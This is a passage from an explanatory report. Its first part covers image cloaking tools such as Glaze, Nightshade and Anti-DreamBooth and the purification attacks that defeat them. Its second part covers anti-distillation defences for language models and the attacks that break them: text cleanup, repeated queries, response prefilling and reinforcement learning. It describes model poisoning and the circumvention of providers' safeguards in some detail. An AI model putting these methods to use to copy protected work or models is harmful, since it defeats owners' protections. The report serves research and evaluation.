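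On CIFAR-10, the authorised ResNet-18 reached 93.89% accuracy, compared with 95.05% when trained on the original pictures. Four unauthorised networks reached between 26% and 36%. The lowest score, 26.12%, came from another ResNet-18 with different initial weights. Distillation raised the range to between 32% and 48%, but without the third goal it would have raised it to between 69% and 87%. Ye and Wang also authorised two networks at once. Both still exceeded 93%, but two unauthorised networks rose to 43.28% and 49.34%, and to more than 50% with distillation. Each additional authorised network would presumably weaken the protection further.

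Ye and Wang assume that attackers can obtain the authorised network, including its architecture and weights. Such attackers could simply use that network, which classifies clean pictures with 93.89% accuracy. The method only stops them from training a different network, which may matter if they need a smaller one or one that fits their other software. To keep attackers from learning the restricted outcome at all, the owner would have to keep the initial weights secret, like a key.

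## Can altered images stop a generator from copying a style or a face?

Perturbing pictures can degrade the imitation when someone fine-tunes a generator on them exactly as downloaded. It works poorly against people who clean the pictures first, and anyone can now download or rent tools that do this well. Most of the evidence concerns artistic style, and independent researchers have tested fewer protections for faces.

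### Copying from a few pictures

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a caption. In Stable Diffusion, the open-weight family that most people copying a style or face use, an encoder compresses each training picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation. Training adds random noise to these numbers, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the denoiser starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

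The generator has already learned from pretraining what harbours, faces and brushstrokes look like. A copier only has to teach it to connect a name with one artist's style, and a few captioned pictures are enough. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and about 18 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. Pretraining Stable Diffusion, by comparison, cost around $600,000. DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, can teach a generator a particular person or object in a similar way. Textual Inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a made-up word that makes the generator draw the subject, sometimes using only five pictures.

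Perturbing new pictures can't remove a style that a generator has already learned. According to the LightShed project's web page, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image mode in March 2025, users could get pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli just by asking. These protections therefore mainly matter for less well-known artists.

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists, and 77% of respondents rated the copies they saw as successful or very successful. Of those who posted their work online, 53% had already posted less or taken work down, or expected to.

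### How the perturbations interfere

Fawkes and LowKey, the tools against face recognition, did poorly when Shan and colleagues tried them against generators. A face recogniser's internal features mostly describe identity, so a small perturbation can change them a lot. A generator has to redraw the whole picture from its features, so they also describe objects, positions and colours, and most of the perturbation changes features unrelated to style.

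Glaze, which the team released as a free program in March 2023, concentrates the change on style. It solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad LPIPS(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

Here x is the artist's picture, δ is the perturbation (which the team calls a cloak), and Φ is the encoder. Ω(x,T) is the same picture redrawn in a different style T by an existing style-transfer model. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people, and p is the largest difference the artist will accept.

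Suppose the illustrator has painted a harbour in soft watercolour. Glaze makes an unpublished version in thick oils, then adjusts the watercolour until the encoder's features for it resemble those for the oil version. Both versions show the same harbour, so matching them mostly changes the features that describe style. A generator trained on a set of such pictures learns to associate her name with a style closer to oils. Glaze picks the target style at random from those fairly far from the artist's own, because a shift to a similar style might go unnoticed.

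Even a partial shift in a generator's features can help protect a style, because any change in them alters the image it produces, whereas a small change in a classifier's features often leaves the label the same. Someone who wants to pass off generated images as the illustrator's work can't use a muddled blend of watercolour and oils.

Anti-DreamBooth, designed to stop people from making fake pictures of a person, interferes with the denoiser instead. In essence, it looks for the perturbation that makes the denoiser's mistakes as large as possible:

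$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,y)\big\|^2$$

Here, z_t is the latent representation of the perturbed picture with noise ε added at strength t, y is the caption, and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The perturbation keeps the denoiser's error large, the reverse of the error-minimising noise used against classifiers. According to *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a loss this high can break the link between the picture and its caption.

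Researchers describe Mist (2023), another tool for artists, in different ways. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, say that it shifts the encoder's output towards another style, as Glaze does. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, say that it misdirects the denoising and leaves more visible marks than Glaze. All these tools change the pictures, whereas a method called IMMA prepares the generator to resist copying.

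### Nightshade

The Glaze team also made Nightshade, which aims to damage the generator for everyone who uses it. For example, it perturbs a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but the encoder's description resembles that of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw dogs incorrectly. According to Martin and colleagues, tens of pictures can be enough, because even huge training sets contain relatively few examples of many concepts. The damage also spreads to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

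*Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool as a deterrent to companies that collect pictures in bulk and ignore requests not to. Disney, for instance, could treat its pictures of Cinderella with Nightshade, and a company that scraped them anyway would risk damaging its own product. The illustrator gains only if enough companies fear this and stop taking her work. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on her pictures at home has no such product to protect.

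### Glaze's first tests

Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare copies with originals by 13 painters and illustrators, four of them living. The artists rated the protection successful 4.6% of the time when the originals had no cloak and 93.3% of the time when they did. The success rate was about 92% against a commercial copying service whose methods the team didn't know, and 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked. With unlearnable examples, by contrast, a classifier recovered most of its accuracy when just a tenth of the data was left clean.

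The team also tested countermeasures against Glaze, and Glaze's success rate never fell below about 85%. However, artists counted an ugly copy as a success for Glaze even if the countermeasure had made it ugly, and several countermeasures damaged the pictures. For example, adding noise to the training pictures taught the generator to draw noisy pictures. The results therefore provide little evidence about copiers who could remove the cloak without harming the picture. The raters also came from artists' professional networks and knew they were judging a protection, which may have made them more generous.

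Outsiders started testing Glaze almost immediately. Spawning, an organisation that records artists' requests to keep their work out of AI training, wrote in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that "we seem to have bypassed it". Shan and colleagues examined two other attempts to bypass Glaze from the first three months and found that neither worked.

A more serious attack, IMPRESS, followed in late 2023. A cloaked picture changes more than a clean one when it passes through the encoder and decoder, so IMPRESS searches for a similar picture that changes less. The Glaze team ran the attackers' code and replied within weeks in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). In their tests, imitations of work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, were full of visible flaws. The attack did better on painters like Monet, whose styles the generator could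 already imitate. It worked badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred clean pictures.

In their reply, Glaze's inventors also objected to the attackers' scoring method, which used CLIP to check whether a copy belonged to the right genre. A badly painted cubist picture would still pass as cubist. The inventors had used a similar score as a supplementary measure in their own paper, but dropped it in October 2023. Their reply relied on example pictures and included no ratings from viewers, so it cast doubt on IMPRESS but didn't measure how much protection was left.

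In 2024, another group presented INSIGHT, an attack on Mist. The attacker photographs the protected picture and uses the photograph to guide the removal of the perturbation. This relies on the fact that a camera records roughly what a person sees. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as sophisticated and carefully tuned, so using it takes some expertise as well as a photograph of every picture.

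### Noisy upscaling

In June 2024, Hönig and colleagues tested whether a copier without such expertise could still imitate protected art. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Five paid online workers then compared each pair of pictures, one from this generator and one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals, and chose the better one for style and, separately, for quality. Workers would choose the picture from the generator trained on protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and never if it worked completely.

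Glaze did badly even before anyone tried to remove it. Workers preferred the copy made from cloaked art over the copy made from clean art 30% of the time. The Glaze team's figures imply at most 10%, because a copy from cloaked art could win only if it succeeded, which happened in 6% of cases, or if the copy from clean art failed, which happened in 4%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to a small difference in fine-tuning, as they used a standard public script instead of the one from Glaze's original tests. Artists can't control which script a copier uses.

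The most effective countermeasure, noisy upscaling, uses a public model trained to enlarge pictures and remove random noise. The model removes much of the protection along with the noise. For the median artist, workers then preferred the copy from protected art more than 40% of the time, whichever of the three tools had protected it. The attack worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply. The attacker doesn't need the generator's weights, only a service that fine-tunes on uploaded pictures. A more complicated attack that used the weights had no clear advantage.

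The raters had no particular training in art. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to do the rating, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help with a study of the tools' weaknesses. The Glaze team had argued that ordinary viewers often can't tell whether a copy succeeds. Even if so, many of an illustrator's clients are ordinary viewers, and she loses the commission if the copy satisfies them.

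An attack that defeated Glaze was published fifteen months after Glaze came out, but the tools it needed already existed at Glaze's release. Glaze 2.0 and Mist 2.0 also failed against the same methods. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 specifically to resist noisy upscaling. By September 2024, *GLEAN* (2024) had described a cleaning model trained on images altered by Glaze 2.1 and called the results promising.

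For faces, this study leaves a gap. Anti-DreamBooth's purpose is to protect people's photographs, and Hönig and colleagues tested it only on artistic style.

### LightShed

Anyone can download a protection tool and use it to make as many pairs of clean and protected pictures as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples made this way to reconstruct only the perturbation in a new picture, if it detects one. LightShed uses the result to decide whether the picture is protected, and subtracts the perturbation if it is.

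LightShed detected 99.98% of the images treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it works against Glaze and that a single trained model can recognise several kinds of protection. Training the network takes more skill than noisy upscaling, but once one attacker has trained it, others can use it. The team shares its code only with researchers who ask for it.

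Martin and colleagues examined why Glaze and Nightshade are so easy to detect. The perturbations these tools add look faint but follow the shapes in the picture and have a regular structure that a network can learn. Applying one tool after the other made this structure easier to find, so artists who use both for extra safety may make the protection easier to detect.

Reliable detection would also weaken the finding that Glaze works when only a quarter of an artist's pictures are cloaked. If an artist has cloaked 20 of the 80 pictures they have online, a copier who can detect the cloaks can train on the other 60, three times as many as fine-tuning needs. Shan and colleagues had tested their own detector, which found fewer than 53% of cloaked pictures. The 99.98% figure is for Nightshade, so detection might be less accurate for Glaze.

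### General image models

All these attackers had to know something about the protections, or at least prepare the pictures with them in mind. In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues showed that this is often unnecessary. They asked ordinary image-editing models, in a short plain-language request, to clean up protected pictures. They didn't adapt the models to any protection or use knowledge of how the protections worked.

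This works because protectors have to keep their perturbations nearly invisible, and these models have learned from enormous collections of clean pictures to redraw what people see. When a model compresses a picture and draws it again, it tends to keep the harbour and the brushstrokes and lose the faint pattern on top of them. Models that compress pictures this way generally did better than DiffPure, an older cleaning method that works directly on the pixels.

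The study covers six protections in eight case studies, four of which are comparisons with specialised attacks. Only Mist and UnGANable try to prevent misuse. UnGANable protects a photograph of a face from manipulation by an older kind of generator, which must reconstruct the face before altering it. SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can tell when someone has fine-tuned a generator on them. The other three, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring, are watermarks, hidden signals that identify a picture. The table gives each protection's failure rate for the image model the team highlighted and for another method. Without an attack, the rate was zero or close to it for all six.

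| Protection | What counts as failure | Image model | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Generator reproduces the person's face | 77.8% | 63.3% (blurring) |
| Mist | CLIP ranks Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses | 74.6% | 48.2% (INSIGHT) |
| SIREN | Owner can't trace the generated picture | 98.4% | 89.9% (DiffPure) |
| PRC | Detector misses the watermark | 74.2% | 72.0% (DiffPure) |
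| VINE | Detector misses the watermark | 12.2% | 2.4% (a watermark remover) |
| Tree-Ring | Detector misses the watermark | 31.9% | 4.4% (UnMarker) |

General models beat the other method in every row, but they didn't always defeat the protection. VINE was barely affected because it hides its signal in broad, gradual changes that survive redrawing. But much of that signal sits near the edges of the picture, and cropping the picture slightly raised the failure rate to 93.4%. UnMarker, an attack made for watermarks, also beat the general models on Tree-Ring when both could crop the picture, with a failure rate of 82% compared with 44%.

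Newer and more capable models generally removed more of the protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five models tested, removed the PRC watermark from 12% of pictures, compared with 74% for FLUX, a much larger model. The team then ran GPT-4o on 100 of the pictures whose watermarks had survived FLUX, and estimated that the two models together would remove 94% of the watermarks. But Stable Diffusion XL, which is older than FLUX, removed the PRC watermark from every picture. Against UnGANable, it did little better than blurring.

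Using a better general model also helped more than specialised training. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on pairs of clean and protected faces raised its success against UnGANable from 63.7% to 69.7%, while Stable Diffusion 3 reached 77.8% without that training. These figures are for the best of eight prompt wordings. The worst gave 63%, so a copier who chose a poor wording would have somewhat less success.

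The tests on Mist matter most to an illustrator, but they have weaknesses. The comparison with INSIGHT used 19 paintings by Van Gogh, whose style the generator had already learned. It scored the copies with CLIP, which both the Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. With the attack, Van Gogh was CLIP's top guess only 4.1% of the time.

The other test compared GPT-4o with noisy upscaling and LightShed, using Textual Inversion on photographs of cats. Viewers judged the pictures made after GPT-4o's cleaning more realistic and more fitting in 87% to 100% of comparisons with the two specialised attacks. They also preferred them to pictures made from unprotected originals more than 80% of the time. But these preferences don't measure how faithfully a picture copies someone's style, and a model that improves a picture may remove the habits that make an artist recognisable.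 The two user studies were also small, with 15 people in one and six in the other. Viewers showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected originals and pictures made from Mist-protected ones that hadn't been cleaned, so it isn't clear how much protection there was to remove.

Glaze wasn't among the six protections. Since it depends on a similarly faint perturbation, the same approach would probably weaken it, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

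Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that anticipate their attack by running the cleaning model while computing the perturbation, which is another form of the two-level problem. They tested this with UnGANable on 17 pictures that their attack had already defeated, and the new protection failed on 83% of them. With SIREN, the attack still removed every trace of the marking. In both cases the optimisation stopped making progress early. The researchers designed these defences themselves from existing protections, so a specialist might do better, but their failure shows that adding the known attack to the optimisation is not enough.

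### The developers' replies

The Glaze team warned in its first paper that a future countermeasure could expose pictures that artists had already cloaked, and it offered Glaze as some help until laws and regulation caught up. After the noisy upscaling attack appeared, the team acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better pictures than the team's own version of the attack. It also said that Glaze 2.1 offered stronger protection and that the effect varied a good deal between styles and artists.

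Hönig and colleagues also found that some artists kept much more protection than others, although the generator copied many of these artists badly even from unaltered pictures. An artist cannot check which group she belongs to.

Another argument is that protection can be worthwhile if it makes copying more expensive, even if a determined copier can defeat it. *Nightshade* argues something similar about bulk collection, where any countermeasure must be run on millions or billions of pictures. At a hypothetical one cent per picture, cleaning five billion pictures would cost $50 million, while cleaning the 20 needed to copy one illustrator would cost 20 cents.

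The evidence gives little support to the cost argument in the illustrator's case. Pleimling and colleagues spent about $73 on GPT-4o for their entire study, and most of their attacks used models that anyone can download for free. Meanwhile, Glaze slightly degrades each picture and originally took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, or nearly two and a half hours for 20. It may still stop copiers who fine-tune on whatever they download and give up when the result looks wrong, but no study has measured how many do.

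The argument is stronger for bulk collection, though LightShed weakens it. A company that can detect protected pictures needs to clean only those. *Nightshade* anticipates detection and argues that artists get what they want if the company discards the pictures it detects. That doesn't hold if the company can clean the pictures instead, which Foerster and colleagues report LightShed can do.

Another argument for cloaking is legal and doesn't depend on how strong the cloak is. US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. Shan, Wu and colleagues suggest that cloaking a picture probably counts as such a measure, and as an explicit refusal to allow training, but they call the matter an open question. If courts agreed, removing a cloak could carry a legal risk far greater than the cost of the computing required.

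Hönig and colleagues warn that weak protection may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept back. By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project. If the cloak fails, an artist who kept posting because she trusted it is worse off than one who posted less, unless the publicity brought her more work than the copies took away.

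### Newer protections

Pleimling and colleagues counted more than 30 papers on protecting images by perturbing them, published in leading journals and conferences since 2024. Three of the protections they attacked, PRC, VINE and SIREN, were new in 2025, so outsiders had tested them within about a year. These three help an owner identify a picture or prove misuse afterwards, but they don't prevent copying.

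Independent tests are harder to find for new tools that try to stop the copying itself. In their August 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues still found little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. Pleimling and colleagues think the most promising approach is VINE's, which spreads broad, gradual changes over the whole picture instead of concentrating them at its edges. DUNE's colour shift, which made training pictures for classifiers harder to clean, also supports this approach. However, an illustrator would have to accept such changes in her colours and shading, where her clients are more likely to see them.

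## Can text be written so that other models learn little from it?

An owner can shift a pixel's colour by 3% unnoticed, but can only keep or replace a word, so every change is visible and some alter the meaning. Li and colleagues, in their survey of unlearnable data, attribute the difficulty of protecting text to this discreteness. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used a surrogate model to search for changes that make a text unlearnable, and found that these could change its meaning even under rules meant to prevent that. Most such methods plant clues to a label, which suits a classifier, but a language model learning to write whole answers has no fixed set of labels to exploit. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on text protected by earlier methods, its average accuracy on six datasets was less than three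 points below the 69.4% reached with clean text. Their own method lowered the average to 51.7% by training a second language model to reword the questions so that a surrogate fine-tuned on them performs worse. Human and AI judges rated the reworded text 2.91 out of 3 for usefulness, against 2.99 for the original. Just over half of the total drop came from one dataset, where accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.7%. The model had scored 78.7% there before any fine-tuning, so an attacker who checks the result can return to the original model and lose only the 13 points that clean text would have added. Zhao and colleagues report that the protection survives paraphrasing and other countermeasures, but they ran those tests themselves.

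A company that sells access to a language model has more options, because it controls how the model writes. Its attacker uses distillation, which means fine-tuning another model (the student) on the answers of the company's model (the teacher). The restricted outcome is the ability that the student gains, and the retained use is whatever paying users do with the answers. Several defences limit how much a student learns from unaltered answers, but in 2026, researchers acting as the attacker recovered most of the ability the student had been denied, with modest extra effort.

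### Why a provider minds

Many current models write out their intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Traces help users check the answer, but they also show a student model how to break a problem down. A competitor can therefore copy an ability for much less than it cost to develop. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that distilled students also often lose the teacher's safeguards. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite a campaign disclosed by Anthropic in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts gathered more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

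Companies can ban suspicious accounts, but Jiang (2026) points out in *DistillGuard* that a copier's request looks the same as a customer's. Leaving steps out of a proof to hinder copiers also hurts customers, since a mathematician may want the same complete proof.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. Several tokens would often serve the reader equally well. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use that freedom to tilt the draw towards tokens that would make a student worse. The teacher draws from

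$$\tilde p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat\Delta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{p_{worse}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{better}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the user's question, y_{<t} is the answer so far, y_t is a candidate for the next token, and p is the teacher's usual probability for it. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The parameter λ sets the strength of the defence, and setting it to zero gives ordinary sampling.

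The term Δ̂ estimates how much a token would harm a student. The company keeps a surrogate model with weights φ and computes g, the gradient of the surrogate's loss on a task it wants to protect. Moving the weights a small distance ε along g gives a copy that is worse at the task, and moving them the same distance the other way gives a better one. The company compares the probabilities that these copies give each candidate token, p_worse and p_better. Δ̂ is positive if the worse copy gives the token a higher probability, because a student that learns to write that token moves towards the worse copy. To a first approximation, Δ̂ is the dot product of g with the gradient of log p_φ(y_t). For unlearnable pictures, a similar dot product near zero meant that training taught the network almost nothing about clean ones. Here the company looks for tokens with a positive dot product, since training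 on them should make the student worse at the task.

In an invented example, the teacher has written "Six boxes hold eight eggs each," and has three candidates for the next token. The temperature is 1.

| Next token | Usual probability | Δ̂ | Probability at λ = 0.1 | Probability at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −5 | 32% | 9% |
| giving | 38% | +5 | 55% | 44% |
| purple | 2% | +20 | 13% | 47% |

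For "purple" at λ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.02 × e^(0.1 × 20), or about 0.148. The three results add up to 1.138, and dividing 0.148 by that total gives 13%. If ε is 0.01, a Δ̂ of 20 means that the worse copy assigns "purple" about one and a half times the probability that the better copy does.

The weaker setting does roughly what the company wants, since "giving" becomes more likely than "so" and the reader loses nothing. But the chance of a nonsense word also rises from one in fifty to about one in eight, and a trace can contain hundreds of tokens. At the stronger setting, a nonsense word is the most likely choice.

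Real output has the same flaw. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports long runs of repetition and irrelevant words at paragraph breaks. The repetition tends to continue because each repeat makes the next more likely. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that reach the right answer through meaningless or mixed-language reasoning. This doesn't affect users who read only the answer, but it prevents others from checking the reasoning.

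The right strength also depends on the surrogate. In one test, the same setting left the teacher at about 82% accuracy with one surrogate but at 21% with a smaller one from the same family.

### Defensive Output Generation

Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), also from 2025, changes the teacher's weights rather than how it samples tokens. According to the summary in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), the company fine-tunes the teacher to keep answering well while making its token probabilities as different as possible from a surrogate model's. In practice, the company retrains only the last layer. Generating each token takes no longer than usual, but the company has to retrain the teacher whenever it wants a stronger or weaker defence.

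*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) applied DOGe to a 12-billion-parameter teacher. On 20 school maths problems, the teacher's responses averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 normally, and took more than five times as long to generate. Many began sensibly and then broke down. A student trained on unfiltered DOGe responses still reached 91% accuracy, because it could learn from the intact beginnings.

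### Cleaning the text and asking again

The paper that introduced antidistillation sampling tested it against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, the student had 3 billion, and the questions came from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. Student accuracy fell by about 40% when teacher accuracy fell by about 20%. The student ended up less accurate than before distillation, so the answers seemed to be harmful to train on.

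In June 2026, Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models, 5,231 questions and training method, but let the attacker clean up the text first. They considered only defence strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. Deleting repeated passages, which takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, raised the student's accuracy above its starting level at every one of these strengths. When a small commercial model also deleted stray words, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher. Ullah and Khojasteh treat that one-to-one rate as the break-even point, because a company could get the same protection by selling a worse model. The commercial model could only delete text, so it can't have added knowledge of its own.

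Attackers can also ask again when an answer is wrong. With the tidying and twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest settings. Stronger settings needed more queries, but Libon and colleagues argue that an attacker can reasonably expect to make them, because customers who need a correct answer also have to ask again when the defence spoils one. If the company allows as many repeat queries as customers need, an attacker can use the same allowance, and with it the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings too.

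How well the protection works also depends on whether the provider lets users write the opening of the model's response. An attacker who could do this gained about five more points and, with larger query budgets, came close to full recovery at every strength in the range. DeepSeek offers this option, but Anthropic removed it from Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Choosing what to learn from

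Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the contest as a minimax problem, in which the company minimises the best result that the attacker can achieve:

$$\inf_{\pi_{rel}\in\Pi_\varepsilon(\pi_{ref})}\ \sup_{\pi_{eff}\in\Pi_\rho(\pi_{rel})}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{eff}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Each π gives a probability for every possible answer to a question. π_ref is the undefended teacher, π_rel is the defended one that users interact with, and π_eff is the mix of answers that the student effectively trains on. The value v(x,y) is how much a student gains from training on answer y to question x. The company moves first and picks π_rel to minimise the highest average value the attacker can get ("inf" is in effect a minimum and "sup" a maximum). To protect users, ε limits how far the defended answers may drift from the undefended teacher's.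 ρ limits how far the attacker can move π_eff from π_rel, because an attacker can favour some of the collected answers over others but can't invent new ones.

If the other side's choice is fixed, each side has a simple best move:

$$\pi_{eff}\propto\pi_{rel}\,e^{\eta v}\qquad\qquad \pi_{rel}\propto\pi_{ref}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

The attacker gives useful answers more weight in training, and the company produces them less often. With η = 1 and two equally common answers with values of +1 and −1, the attacker would give the +1 answer 88% of the weight. Antidistillation sampling approximates the company's strategy, using gradients to measure an answer's value. The attacker can also use gradients, but needs some solved problems to compute them.

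Allouah and colleagues also propose Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation. They treat an answer as valuable to a student when the teacher gives it a much higher probability than a surrogate model does. The company multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power, which makes the teacher more likely to produce text that the surrogate could also have written. The table gives their results on GSM8K with the same teacher and student as before. The third column shows the student's accuracy when it gives all answers equal weight, and the fourth shows its accuracy when it gives more weight to the useful ones.

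| Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Against the student that chooses its weights, antidistillation sampling lowers both the teacher's and the student's scores by five points, so the teacher again loses as much as the student. Users also wait nearly three times as long. The defence did a little better on a harder set of maths problems, where the teacher lost less than one point and the same kind of student scored 13.5%, compared with 15.3% without the defence. However, generation took almost four times as long.

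This attacker made no extra queries and didn't edit the text, so an attacker who combined all these methods would probably recover more. Discarding whole traces that looked broken was much less effective, raising a student's accuracy under antidistillation sampling by only 2.6 points. Damaged traces often also contain sound reasoning, which may be why editing them, as Libon and colleagues did, works better than discarding them.

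### Training the student further

Developers of reasoning models often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training makes its correct attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether antidistillation sampling still matters after that step. They used a student with half a billion parameters and three strengths of defence, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level.

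All three strengths of the defense hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker strengths had almost caught up with a student trained on undefended answers. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so even the defended answers helped the attacker. Only the strongest defense did lasting damage, but the teacher lost 86% of its accuracy, which would make it of little use to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. The models in this test were tiny, and the result may differ for larger ones.

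OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use a different defence, hiding the full trace and showing users a summary. According to Javaheri and colleagues, a weak model can expand such summaries into approximate traces which, after reinforcement learning, help a student model about as much as the full traces would.

### Paraphrasing and rewriting

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried to avoid nonsense by shifting the teacher's internal activity so that the teacher writes in an awkward style, such as dense jargon, a digression on an unrelated subject, or a false start that it later corrects. The answers mostly stay correct. On GSM8K, three students lost between 9% and just over 11% of their accuracy, and a stronger student lost 6% to 7%.

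Student accuracy stayed low after a paraphrasing model swapped words and reordered sentences, because the digressions and false starts remained. Rewriting the text with a strong general model removed the protection. The wordier styles became especially easy to learn from once rewritten, perhaps because they contain more detail. The rewriting model had 14 billion parameters and the teacher 12 billion, so the rewriter may have contributed some of its own skill, and an attacker who has such a model has less need of this teacher. Rewriting would still help someone copy a much stronger teacher, if a weaker model can clean up that teacher's text equally well.

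Only users flagged as copiers get the awkward styles, so the scheme doesn't affect honest customers as long as the company identifies copiers correctly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector and didn't measure what happens to customers it flags by mistake. They did simulate missed copiers. The student did about as well as with no defence when half or fewer of the collected answers were in an awkward style, and the damage became pronounced only at three quarters.

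### Taking the reasoning away

A company can also remove some or all of the reasoning. Hartman and colleagues wait until the teacher model has finished, then delete the sentences that most influence the rest of its reasoning trace, often plans and self-corrections. This can't change the final answer, and students learn less, but the traces become harder to follow. On GSM8K, an AI judge's average score for the traces fell from 4.89 out of 5 to 4.68 when the method removed up to five sentences, and to 3.12 when it removed up to ten.

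Another group's method of rewriting traces in effect removed the reasoning. It seemed to do far better, cutting a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% without lowering the teacher's, but Allouah and colleagues found that the median trace in the group's released data had shrunk from 240 words to two.

Jiang compared nine settings of simpler defences under the same conditions, with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 10,000 questions. The table shows the strongest setting of each type. The conversation score is out of 10, and the last column is the accuracy a customer would get from the defended teacher.

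| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Make 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Give final answers only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

The first three defences reduced maths accuracy more for customers than for the student. Only giving final answers alone substantially limited the student's learning, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that the student can still learn coding from final answers because a program contains its own reasoning. These tests used the simplest kind of attacker, and the teacher and student came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier.

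The teacher's fall in accuracy in the last row, from 78.4% to 12.6%, is odd, though, because the company removes the reasoning after the teacher has worked out the answer, so the answer should be as accurate as before. The filter may have removed or garbled many of the answers too, in which case removing only the reasoning would harm customers who just want an answer much less than this row suggests. If the filter did the same to the training data, missing reasoning explains only part of the student's fall.

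### What final answers still give away

Allouah and colleagues measured the value of reasoning more directly by training a 3-billion-parameter student with and without it. On GSM8K, training on questions with bare answers raised the student's score from 0.8% to only 3.4%, while training on reasoning traces from three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The gap was much smaller on the harder maths set, where the student scored 11.3% with bare answers and 12% to 16% with traces. Hiding the reasoning therefore gave strong protection on GSM8K but little on the harder set.

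These students only imitated what they received. Jiang points out that an attacker could also use correct final answers to train the student on its own attempts at reasoning, although he didn't test this. Reinforcement learning works in much this way, since it needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but doesn't need traces. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation from full traces alone in almost every comparison that Javaheri and colleagues made.

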